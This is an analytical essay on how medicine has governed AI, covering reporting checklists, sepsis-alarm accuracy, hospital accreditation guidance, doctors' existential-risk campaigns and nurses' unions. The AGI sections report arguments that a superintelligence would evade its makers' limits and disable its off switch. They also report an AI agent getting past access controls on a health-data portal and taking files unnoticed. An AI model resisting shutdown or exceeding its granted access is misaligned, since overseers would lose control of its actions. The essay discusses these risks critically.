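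In September 2020, Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published the CONSORT-AI extension in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. They had drafted 29 possible items and asked 103 people, including clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, company representatives, regulators and patients, to rate them. In January 2020, 31 of them met in Birmingham for two days and voted on each item, which needed 80% support to pass. The group behind the guideline included editors from *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *Lancet* journals and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, staff of the FDA and its British counterpart, and employees of Google Health and AstraZeneca.

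Fourteen items passed. Several would have exposed weaknesses in the earlier studies:

- **Errors.** Researchers must report any analysis of the AI's mistakes and how they found them, or justify not having done one.
- **Human use of the output.** They must explain how the AI's results fed into decisions. If a program gives a percentage risk of skin cancer, for example, the report should state what percentage led a doctor to remove the mole.
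- **Human handling of the input.** They must state whether people selected or prepared the data and how much expertise that took. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a failure was the software's or the user's.
- **Poor data.** They must explain what happened when a scan was blurred or a measurement was missing. This item got only 77% of the vote at first, and passed with 97% after the group reworded it.
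- **Version and access.** They must identify the version of the algorithm and state whether others can obtain it.

The item on errors came from a recurring worry in the discussions. AI can make mistakes that no person would predict or notice, and hospitals can install the same program in many places at once. Liu and colleagues therefore warned that the consequences could be "catastrophic", meaning large-scale harm to patients, not a threat to humanity.

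The checklist governs only what researchers disclose. A team that never analysed the AI's errors can still comply fully by saying so and explaining why. The group also left out systems that keep learning after release, because it knew of no real examples in healthcare. These systems were the radiology societies' main worry in their letter to the FDA that year.

CONSORT-AI covers only randomised trials, which come late in a product's development. Other groups have written checklists for the rest:

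| Guideline | Year | Type of research |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Plans for randomised trials |
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Results of randomised trials |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Small, early studies in real clinics |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Models that predict or diagnose a condition |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Studies of large language models |
| CHART | 2025 | Studies of chatbots that give health advice |
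| STARD-AI | 2025 | Accuracy of diagnostic tests |

Liu and colleagues developed SPIRIT-AI alongside CONSORT-AI. Researchers publish a trial's plan before they know the results, so readers can compare the plan with the final report and see whether researchers dropped an inconvenient measure. DECIDE-AI covers how people use the software in the most detail. It requires researchers to report how often users disagreed with the AI and why, as well as errors by the system and its users. TRIPOD+AI requires them to state what expertise a model's users will need. Together the checklists cover a product's testing from its first test on old records to a full trial, like the phases of drug research, but no rule requires a company to go through every stage.

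### Testing a sepsis alarm

Sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test of it.

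The Michigan researchers tested the alarm on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 6.6%. At an alert threshold of 6, the alarm flagged 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. The other 6,128 flagged stays were false alarms among 35,903 stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83%.

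These figures determine how far a nurse or doctor should believe an alert. In 1,000 stays, about 66 patients have sepsis, and the program flags 22 of them. It also flags about 159 of the 934 patients who do not have sepsis. So 22 of 181 alerts are true:

(0.33 × 0.066) ÷ (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12

About one alert in eight was correct. As in the brain-bleed example, this is largely because the condition is rare. If it were as common as disease was in a typical test set that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed (44%), about 60% of the same program's alerts would be correct.

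Even a correct alert doesn't help if the doctor has already started treatment. The Michigan researchers found that the program flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

Epic disputed the findings and argued for a higher alert threshold, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the program would then miss more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called a definition based only on billing codes "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful. A company's figures can therefore be correct without giving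 a hospital much of the information it needs.

Later studies helped to explain the poor results. One of the program's predictors was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the program can give the right patient a high score without giving the doctor new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the program did no better than chance in a test that used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or medical tests.

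Results also varied between hospitals. The usual measure is the chance that a program scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers got 0.63 in 2021. Outside tests of the same program ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

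Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had each made this adjustment. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, about as well as Epic had reported from its own tests, and did better than the old version at every site.

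False alarms remained common. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that the program caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest figure, barely above the 12% reported in 2021, although the new version caught a much larger share of cases. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Catching 60% of cases required a threshold score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had far more false alarms with Michigan's. This difference is a strong argument for local testing, which the radiology societies had come to support through their own experience with imaging software.

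Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new alarm saved lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original despite several critical studies, and Epic had not withdrawn it.

### Whether researchers and buyers use the checklists

The best evidence on compliance is *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024), which checked 65 AI trials published after CONSORT-AI. The typical trial met 90% of the full checklist, which combines the 14 AI items with 37 older ones. Only ten teams said they had used CONSORT-AI, so much of this compliance probably came from ordinary good practice.

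Compliance was uneven. All 65 reports explained how the AI's output contributed to decisions, and 77% met the item on errors. That figure includes trials where Martindale and colleagues judged the item not applicable, so fewer than 77% may have contained an error analysis. Only 42% stated whether others could get access to the AI or its code, and only 20% identified the AI's version. Leaving out the version is a serious omission for software that companies update often, because a hospital reading about a successful trial cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one tested.

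Journals could easily fix this by refusing such papers. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care*, a 2022 article, noted that acceptance of the new checklists depended on journals adopting them. But in May 2023, of the 52 journals that published the 65 trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the older CONSORT list. Trials in journals that required the older list satisfied 92% of items, compared with 82% in journals that required neither. Stricter journals may also attract better trials, so the requirement may explain only part of the gap.

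Several of the people who assessed the trials, including Liu, had helped write CONSORT-AI. They had some interest in finding that it worked, but they reported no clear improvement over time. Although reporting was good, half the trials had 186 participants or fewer, and 60% took place at a single centre.

Compliance looks worse in some research done before trials. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* assessed 27 studies of AI that looks for swelling of the optic nerve against CLAIM, a separate checklist for medical imaging. Most studies fell short of the checklist, and most left out patients' clinical and demographic information. Without it, a hospital cannot tell whether the patients studied resembled its own.

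There is less evidence that regulators or buyers rely on the checklists. The FDA contributed to CONSORT-AI, but a company using the 510(k) route usually has no randomised trial to report. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI when they tested Epic's new alarm, so hospitals have a clear account of its performance. But they also noted that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them first. Checklists for research papers have no effect on products that hospitals buy without any published research.

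### The 2025 guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission can reach those hospitals more directly. This private body inspects and accredits American hospitals, many of which rely on its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. In June 2025, The Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. The partners hoped to bring good AI practice to more than 80% of the country's healthcare organisations. CHAI (2025) announced the partners' first guidance that September.

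*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, covers seven subjects: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias, and staff training. It applies to administrative software as well as clinical tools. It recommends that before buying a tool, a hospital ask the seller how it was validated, how the seller looked for bias, and whether the seller will tune or test it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. The hospital should then make sure that someone has tested the tool on local data. Once the tool is in use, the hospital should keep checking it, and do so more often if it influences clinical decisions.

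A hospital that followed this advice with Epic's first sepsis alarm would probably have discovered the false alarms before its nurses did. It would still have had to decide whether one correct alert in eight was good enough, because the guidance sets no minimum for accuracy. Omitting a minimum is partly reasonable, since a false cancer diagnosis does much more harm than a false sepsis alarm, which takes a few minutes to deal with. But it leaves a hospital with no statisticians little help with the hardest decision. The guidance also allows hospitals to rely on the seller or another outside party for monitoring, which is realistic for small hospitals but weakens the check on the seller.

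The Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend that hospitals anonymously report AI-related harm and near misses to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across them. If twenty hospitals each notice one odd failure after an update, only somebody with all twenty reports is likely to connect them. Reporting is voluntary, and the two organisations openly wanted to avoid new regulation that might hold back innovation. Voluntary schemes tend to miss the hospitals that monitor least, because those hospitals can't report failures they haven't noticed.

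In June 2026 CHAI released detailed playbooks developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations, and the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, separate from the accreditation that hospitals need. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification covers how a hospital governs, monitors and explains its use of AI, and does not certify any product. A certified hospital could therefore be using a poor sepsis alarm, though it should have a process for finding that out. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, announced in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it was the first health network to earn the certification.

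### Whether fear for jobs played a part

Clinical researchers wrote the reporting rules, but the dates show that the checklists were not simply a response to the critical reviews. Liu's group registered CONSORT-AI as a project in May 2019, four months before publishing its review of 82 studies. Nagendran and colleagues published their review in March 2020, after the Birmingham vote. Liu's review did supply ideas for some of the checklist items, and Gary Collins and Hugh Harvey worked on both Nagendran's review and CONSORT-AI. The reviews and the rules came from overlapping groups of people who had already decided that AI research needed better reporting.

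The effect of outside testing on Epic is less certain. The new alarm came out a year after the Michigan study, and Wong and colleagues write that it addressed earlier concerns about the program's methods. But companies replace old software anyway, and other hospitals had their own complaints. The link to the Joint Commission's guidance is weaker still. The guidance's advice on local testing fits the sepsis case well but does not mention it. The Commission drew on a survey of hospitals, a meeting of healthcare groups and several existing frameworks, any of which could have supplied the same advice.

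Little in the reporting rules or the calls for outside testing suggests fear for jobs. In CONSORT-AI, Liu and colleagues note that the same AI could be "replacing, augmenting or adjudicating" parts of a clinical decision, and ask only that researchers state which. They treat replacement as one possible use of a product, and a trial of autonomous software can meet every item on the checklist. Martindale and colleagues classed about a third of the AI in the 65 trials they reviewed as autonomous.

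The story of AI replacing doctors did have an indirect influence, because headlines about machines that beat doctors gave Nagendran and colleagues a reason to check the research. Medical societies could also have influenced the guidelines through their journals. The American Medical Association publishes *JAMA* and the British Medical Association owns *The BMJ*, though both journals' editors work independently. Published papers rarely reveal worries about income, so the lack of any mention does not prove that nobody had them.

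The content of the rules is better evidence. Doctors who wanted to protect their work could have asked for a physician to review every output, as the radiology societies did. Liu and colleagues asked for information that would make a good result for AI more convincing, even if the AI worked alone. The group had its own interests, since people who run trials and edit journals benefit when more trials are required. That could lead them to ask for more evidence than a low-risk tool needs, but it gives them no reason to want results that favor doctors over AI.

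## Doctors who called AI a threat to human existence

A few doctors have warned that AI could be catastrophic for humanity as a whole, whereas Liu and colleagues used "catastrophic" for errors that harm many patients at once. In May 2023 an international group that included two leaders of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) called for a halt to developing self-improving AI that could match people at any task. In September 2026 a new group, Physicians for AI Safety, began asking doctors to sign a warning that lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The campaigners have received some news coverage, but it is hard to find any trace of their argument in the rules for medical AI.

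### Misuse of the AI that already exists

Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues treated two kinds of AI separately in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023). Narrow AI does a limited range of tasks, such as recognising faces, and was already in wide use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to learn and perform the full range of tasks that people can, and was still hypothetical at the time. A press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, lists three ways Federspiel and colleagues thought misused narrow AI could harm health.

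One threat is manipulation and surveillance. AI can sort enormous collections of personal data, and the group cited its role in subverting elections in Kenya, the United States and France. Governments can use similar methods to watch and control people. China combines face recognition with records of people's finances, movements and dealings with the police, and at least 75 other countries had been expanding AI surveillance. Manipulation could harm health through a long chain of events in which fake images and targeted messages weaken trust, distrust leads to conflict, and conflict injures people. Each step is plausible, but researchers disagree about how much targeted messages change votes, so the amount of harm is hard to predict.

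Autonomous weapons, which find and attack people without human supervision, would do harm much more directly. Federspiel and colleagues warned that manufacturers could fit them to small drones and produce them cheaply, making it possible to kill "at an industrial scale".

The group treated job loss as a cause of ill health. It cited estimates that AI would eliminate tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over the coming decade, and pointed out that unemployment is strongly associated with poor health. Some of that association probably exists because illness also makes people lose their jobs. The group added that automation had so far tended to move income from workers to the owners of capital, and that people were giving little thought to policies that would keep the unemployed healthy.

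Radiologists in 2016 feared for their own jobs, whereas the 2023 analysis covers workers in general and presents doctors as professionals who know what unemployment does to health. The two worries also call for different remedies, since a rule that a doctor must review every scan protects some doctors' jobs but does nothing for a driver who is laid off. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) covered both worries, following its account of the analysis with a newspaper column by Marc Siegel, a professor of medicine at New York University, who asked what would stop insurers from "replacing me with a cheaper, more predictable AI robot".

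Federspiel and colleagues also mentioned dangers to patients, including errors, breaches of privacy and wider inequalities. The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023) highlighted their example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter, a device that measures blood oxygen through the skin. It gave readings that were too high in patients with darker skin, who then got too little treatment. Ordinary pulse oximeters make the same error without AI, so this is a poor example of a danger from AI.

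### The case for halting self-improving AI

The group argues that AGI could endanger people even if no one misuses it. People are trying to build machines "vastly more intelligent and powerful than ourselves". Firstpost's *Threat To Humanity* reports the group's argument that a machine able to change its own code could learn to get around the limits its makers had set, and then develop its own objectives. If it were connected to the internet, and through it to vehicles, robots and weapons, it could harm or subjugate people, intentionally or not.

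Federspiel and colleagues therefore called for a ban on certain types of AI and a moratorium on self-improving AGI. They also asked health professionals to campaign for safe AI on the basis of the precautionary principle, which holds that if something could do grave enough harm, a lack of proof that it is dangerous is not a good reason to allow it.

The argument depends heavily on that principle, because its other steps show only that a disaster is possible. Doctors apply something similar to drugs, which companies may not sell until trials have shown that they work and are acceptably safe. But a drug company can start with a few volunteers, and a regulator can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful. If a self-improving system escaped control, nobody could count on withdrawing it. This is a reason for more caution than with drugs, but it also makes it unclear what evidence could justify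 lifting the moratorium. The radiology societies' 2020 request that the FDA wait before allowing autonomous AI had the same weakness.

BMJ Group labels the piece, which went through outside peer review, as analysis and opinion. AI researchers had already given similar warnings about AGI, and its call for a moratorium also followed earlier ones. The piece was new in that doctors were making the argument in a medical journal.

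Like Hinton's forecast about radiologists, the claim became more sweeping as others repeated it. The proposed moratorium covered self-improving AGI, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose 'existential threat,' physicians warn in BMJ* correctly reported. BMJ Group's own headline described a halt to AI research and development, and Firstpost's described a ban on AI. A ban that broad would have stopped work on the mammography software that Swedish researchers were testing at the time. Federspiel and colleagues had not asked for that, and they thought AI offered promising solutions in healthcare.

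### The example of nuclear disarmament

Ruth Mitchell, a neurosurgeon who chaired IPPNW's board, and Carlos Umaña, its co-president, wrote the analysis with three others. American and Soviet doctors, including Bernard Lown and Yevgeniy Chazov, founded the organisation in 1980. It taught leaders and the public on both sides of the Cold War what a nuclear war would do to people's health, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

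Doctors had campaigned on nuclear weapons before that. A survey in St Louis found excessive amounts of radioactive strontium-90 in children's teeth, and the American group Physicians for Social Responsibility lobbied against weapons tests. Both influenced President Kennedy's decision to sign the 1963 treaty against above-ground testing. Governments had other reasons to limit testing and, later, to slow the arms race, so it is hard to tell how much difference the doctors made. But they had at least shown that a medical campaign could reach heads of state on a subject outside clinical practice.

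The comparison with AI is weakest on evidence. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could measure strontium-90 in teeth, and doctors had treated survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Doctors have no patients injured by AGI to examine, and medical training does not prepare them to judge whether such a system would escape control. They know more about some of the ways it could cause a catastrophe, especially engineered diseases.

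In Abbott's terms, doctors who call AGI a health threat are claiming a new problem for their profession, much as medicine once claimed alcoholism, whereas anesthesiologists were defending work they already did. There is also less reason to suspect these doctors of self-interest. A halt to AGI would protect them from being replaced by it, but it would protect everyone else too, and the narrow software that competes with radiologists would stay on the market.

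IPPNW itself makes two more limited demands on its AI page. It calls on the nine nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and on governments not to look to nuclear power to meet AI's demand for energy. Neither demand concerns AGI. A working group that IPPNW set up in October 2025 coordinates the campaign, and in July 2026 the organisation argued for a "permanent firewall" between AI and nuclear weapons at a summit of Nobel laureates at the Vatican's Castel Gandolfo.

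IPPNW argues that false alarms have nearly caused nuclear war several times, and that people prevented it by disregarding protocol or not carrying out orders. This is also an existential-risk argument, but it does not depend on a superintelligent machine, because a fairly simple program that misclassified a technical fault as an attack could start a nuclear war.

### Armitage's complaint of neglect

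Two years after the *BMJ Global Health* analysis, Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner (GP), complained in *Artificial general intelligence* (2025) that health professionals had paid "almost no regard" to the threat from AGI. Armitage holds an honorary post at the University of Nottingham, and the essay appeared in *BJGP Life*, a website for GPs.

Armitage divides the danger into misuse and misalignment. In misuse, people deploy AGI to do harm, for example by altering hospital records or designing a new pathogen. In misalignment, the system pursues a goal in a way its makers never wanted. An AGI with the goal of improving maternal health might forcibly sterilise women, because women who cannot become pregnant cannot die in childbirth. The example works well for a medical audience because any doctor would share the goal.

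He also wrote that a superintelligence would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch to stop its creators from thwarting its goals. Being switched off would interfere with most goals, but researchers disagree about whether training would produce a system that pursues its goals single-mindedly enough to do this. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends heavily on the answer.

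Was he right about the neglect? His own essay supports the complaint by accident, since its 22 references do not include Federspiel and colleagues. Other medical writers had touched on the subject, usually in passing:

- *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health*, from 2020, set human-like general intelligence aside as "still a distant vision" and moved on to bias and other current problems.
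- *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, from 2024, covered doctors' fear of obsolescence, the loss of their skills and the existential threat in quick succession. It treated a rogue person using AI to make a biological weapon as more plausible than AI that becomes self-aware.
- *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats*, also from 2024, discussed AI and catastrophic biological risk.

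*Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, a peer-reviewed paper calling for collaboration, agrees with Armitage that existential risks "remain largely outside mainstream public health activities". Armitage's phrase "almost no regard" seems about right for AGI but a little too strong for AI-related catastrophes in general.

That September, *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) called for a coalition of health professionals to document AI's effects on health as rigorously as IPPNW had documented those of atomic weapons. The coalition would study how automation affects mental health, assess AI-enabled biological threats and translate researchers' abstract worries into terms politicians could use. Armitage thought doctors were suited to this because the public trusts them and they are used to explaining risks. That trust is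 a reason people would listen to doctors about AGI, but it isn't evidence that the doctors are right.

Euan Lawson, the editor of the *British Journal of General Practice*, also reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone (Lawson, 2025). He found them "grimly persuasive" and wanted readers to press policymakers to act. He cited Hinton's "gut" estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction. Doctors who remember Hinton's forecast about radiologists may discount this estimate somewhat, but his main mistakes then were about timing and the demand for scans, which have little to do with whether people can control a superintelligence.

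### A sentence for doctors to sign

A year later, Armitage got something like his coalition when he and two others founded Physicians for AI Safety. Deaton (2026), in *Physicians For AI Safety*, a post on an Iowa political blog, reproduces a letter in which he asked another doctor to sign the group's statement. The one-sentence statement calls for making the prevention of "severe harm from AI" a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Ira Helfand, a veteran of IPPNW, had already signed.

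The wording comes almost entirely from the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which AI researchers and company leaders signed in 2023. Armitage had quoted it in both of his articles. The earlier statement also contains the phrase "a global priority" and mentions pandemics and nuclear war. By the wording test, this is clear evidence that AI researchers influenced doctors.

The doctors made one important change, replacing "the risk of extinction" with "severe harm". Armitage explained that the sentence was brief so that people could sign it without endorsing any particular forecast or policy. A doctor who worries only about faulty sepsis alarms could sincerely sign it. That should attract more signatures, but it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how many doctors fear extinction.

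In his letter, Armitage cites a recent incident as the reason for acting now. He writes that an OpenAI agent got past the access controls of an Australian government portal for health data and took files that were not public, and that the company noticed only weeks later. Australia's prime minister, he adds, revealed this on 24 September. If his account is accurate, the incident is good evidence that developers cannot always control their systems or detect what those systems do. It is much weaker evidence of a risk of extinction, which would require a system that people could not stop even after they noticed what it was doing.

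Deaton wrote that six prominent physician organisations joined in making the statement. This looks like a mix-up with a separate document, the American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), which six American societies, including the American Medical Association (AMA), issued on 1 October. It concerns the role of AI in healthcare. Deaton also linked the new group to remarks on 29 September by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who said that AI's second opinion was "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Those remarks concern doctors' authority, and Armitage's letter does not mention them.

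### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker, Atuire and three other colleagues made the main objection in medical ethics to calling AI a threat to human existence. They argued that warnings of doom sell "too well", making biased algorithms, invented facts and breaches of privacy look trivial by comparison and drawing attention and money away from people AI is already hurting. They connected such warnings with longtermism, the view that the welfare of the vast number of people who may live in the future should guide what we do now. They would start instead with the power of the large technology companies.

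Federspiel and colleagues do not appear to have answered this criticism directly, but their analysis avoids much of it. They wrote mostly about harms that had begun or were close, and they too wanted checks on corporate power. The precautionary principle also does not require counting future people. Kellis (2025) separated preventing extinction from longtermism more explicitly in *Existential Health Care Ethics*, the introduction to an August 2025 issue of the *AMA Journal of Ethics*. Kellis accused some longtermists of work that perpetuates inequality and eugenics, but still urged doctors to help prevent human extinction. The issue has articles on nuclear war, infectious disease and environmental threats, but none with AI in its title.

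Jecker and colleagues offered no measurements in their post of whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Coverage of the 2023 analysis gives a little evidence on both sides. Headlines featured the "existential threat", as they would predict. But Axios and *The Irish Times* also reported on job losses or biased medical devices, and some of their readers might not have opened a story on either subject alone. Even the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in AI development, promoted the analysis by listing harms to patients, data privacy and health inequalities, according to Common Dreams.

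Prominent talk about extinction did not crowd bias, privacy, local testing and monitoring out of hospital rules. The Joint Commission's 2025 guidance and the radiologists' 2026 standards deal with these subjects, and both came after two or more years of such talk.

Some doctors reject the premise. Dave Mummery, commenting on Lawson's review, cited the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer manipulating symbols understands nothing. Lawson replied that people use "AI" for everything from a "glorified spellchecker" to a machine that could kill us all, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that Searle's argument concerns what a machine understands, while the danger depends on what it can do. For example, a chess program beats people whether or not it understands chess.

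### Effects on clinical rules

The doctors' warnings reached newspapers and websites in several countries, but the moratorium did not happen. The leading American documents on AI in medicine address other issues. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, from August 2026, distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. The AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* introduces a framework of five responsibilities for physicians. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, summarised its message as insisting that doctors remain central to patient care. The seven subjects in the Joint Commission's guidance do not include loss of control over AI, and CONSORT-AI does not cover even ordinary medical software that keeps learning after release. Bodies elsewhere, such as the World Medical Association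 and the British Medical Association, have their own policies, so the American documents cannot establish the view of organised medicine as a whole.

IPPNW's demand that people keep control of nuclear weapons sounds similar to medical societies' demand that a clinician keep control of decisions about patients. But the medical demand predates the 2023 analysis, so it can't have come from there. Congress wrote the clinician's ability to check software into law in 2016, and the radiology societies asked for physician oversight in 2020.

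Extinction does not appear in these documents, but that is weak evidence that doctors have considered the argument and rejected it. A hospital committee can test a sepsis alarm on its own patients, but it cannot test whether a future system would resist being switched off, and it has no power over the company that builds it. Device regulators and state licensing boards are no better placed. Federspiel and colleagues addressed their demands to governments and asked for international agreement, as the campaigners against nuclear weapons had done. Even if governments had met every demand, hospitals might have chosen their software in the same way, unless the moratorium also covered the general-purpose models on which more and more medical tools depend.

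## Nurses' unions and associations on staffing and bedside algorithms

Unionised nurses can bargain directly with the hospitals that buy AI software, and can strike if bargaining fails, whereas the doctors who warned of extinction had to appeal to governments. National Nurses United (NNU), the largest American union of registered nurses, argues that hospitals use AI to manage with fewer nurses and that this harms patients. The American Nurses Association (ANA), a professional body, accepts AI that stays under nurses' judgment. By late 2026, nurses in at least four states had won contract clauses on AI, and Oregon had made it illegal to call software a nurse. The clauses give nurses a say over AI and often a right to overrule it. They do less to protect jobs, and did not protect those of twelve nurses at a Bronx hospital that summer.

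### An association and a union

In *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022), the ANA relied on its code of ethics, under which technologies are "adjunct to, not replacements for, the nurse's knowledge and skill". It accepted that AI could assist with or take over feeding, hygiene, fetching, and dispensing medication or adjusting the dose. Its main worry about this was that nurses would touch patients less often and patients would feel less cared for. The statement does not address how many nurses a ward needs.

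NNU approaches AI first as a staffing issue. In April 2024, hundreds of members of its California affiliate protested against Kaiser Permanente, a large hospital and insurance group. They accused it of rushing untested AI into use to displace nurses and of putting patients at risk, as Fox reported in *Nurses have a deep distrust of AI*. Five days later, nearly 100 nurses gathered in Nashville, partly to press the hospital chain HCA on AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*. In May, the union called for an immediate pause on new AI in health care. It appeals to the precautionary principle, as did the doctors who wanted a moratorium on AGI.

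The two organisations also disagree about secrecy. In its "bill of rights" for nurses and patients, National Nurses United claims a right to see the data and clinical research behind AI recommendations. The ANA wrote that trade secrets make such expectations "unrealistic", yet under its code nurses remain accountable for their practice "even in instances of system or technology failure". By contrast, the company behind the autonomous eye test accepted liability because a family doctor could not catch the test's mistakes, and a nurse who can neither inspect nor overrule a program is in much the same position.

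Professional bodies have since moved a little towards the union's position, describing AI as a risk to the profession as well as to patients. The Australian College of Nursing (2024) supports AI with safeguards, so that it does not compromise "patient safety, nursing care delivery, or the profession more broadly". The American Nurses Association (2026) released a report calling for nurse-led guardrails to protect patients, nurses and the profession.

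### What a nurse can overrule

The most direct argument about staffing is over acuity scores, which rate how ill or fragile a patient is. Software calculates the score from the patient's electronic record and predicts how many hours of nursing the patient will need, and managers can use the total to decide how many nurses to schedule. If a ward has 24 patients and the software predicts two hours for each in an eight-hour shift, the total is 48 hours, or six nurses. If the patients really need two and a half hours each, the total is 60 hours, and six nurses have to do the work of seven and a half.

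Cathy Kennedy, an NNU vice president who works at Kaiser, described how such an error can compound. The software has only the information that nurses have entered. When busy nurses enter it late, the score comes out too low, the next shift is short of staff, and its nurses enter information even later. A nurse who disagrees with a score can give that patient more time, but has to take it from another patient, because overruling the software at the bedside does not add staff to the ward.

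Deterioration alerts, such as Epic's sepsis alarm, warn staff when a patient's risk score gets too high. A nurse can examine the patient and decide that the alarm is false, or call a doctor when there has been no alarm. But the nurse may be unable to change the score itself, which matters if a doctor or discharge planner relies on it later. Hospitals have a decent reason to lock the score, because they would lose track of the program's accuracy if nurses could edit it freely. A hospital could keep the original score and record the nurse's disagreement beside it.

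A nurse's right to overrule software offers limited protection when the software writes handover notes. Nurses traditionally brief each other when one takes over a patient from another, but some hospitals now have software write the summary. Jeff Breslin, an NNU vice president in Michigan, said he had seen summaries that left out that a patient had Covid-19 or a severely weakened immune system. The nurse going off duty can correct such a note after reading it, but the nurse coming on duty cannot overrule an omission without knowing about it. A rule that the two must still talk would therefore protect patients better than a right to overrule.

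Remote monitoring uses cameras, microphones and sensors, and sometimes a nurse at a screen in another building. Some devices turn images and sound into pain scores or wound assessments. If the nurse in the room cannot change a pain score that is too low, the patient may wait longer for relief. Nurses disagree about this technology. Kane, the executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), a union affiliated with NNU, complained that some nurses were repeating employers' claim that automation and "virtual nursing" could relieve overwork. Those nurses could be right if a hospital adds the remote nurse to the ward's usual staff, but if the remote nurse replaces someone on the ward, they may see a patient fall when nobody is close enough to help.

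### The union's survey

NNU's evidence that these tools go wrong comes mainly from a survey of more than 2,300 registered nurses and union members, conducted between January and March 2024.

| Nurses asked | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | 60% |
| Those whose employer used acuity software (half of respondents) | Their own assessment did not match the score | 69% |
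| Those whose employer used automated handovers | The summary did not match their assessment | 48% |
| Those in facilities with image and sound devices | Could not change the software's assessments | 29% |
| Those in facilities that scored patients' outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge | Could not modify the scores | 40% |

The union did not explain in its press release how it recruited these nurses or how many it asked. The respondents equal about 1% of its membership, and nurses with a grievance about software were probably more likely to reply. Some of the percentages also describe small groups. About 12% of respondents, or roughly 280 people, said a computer generated their handovers, so the 48% represents around 130.

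Others have overgeneralized the survey results. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that 29% of respondents couldn't override AI with their own judgment, but that figure covers only respondents whose workplaces had one kind of device.

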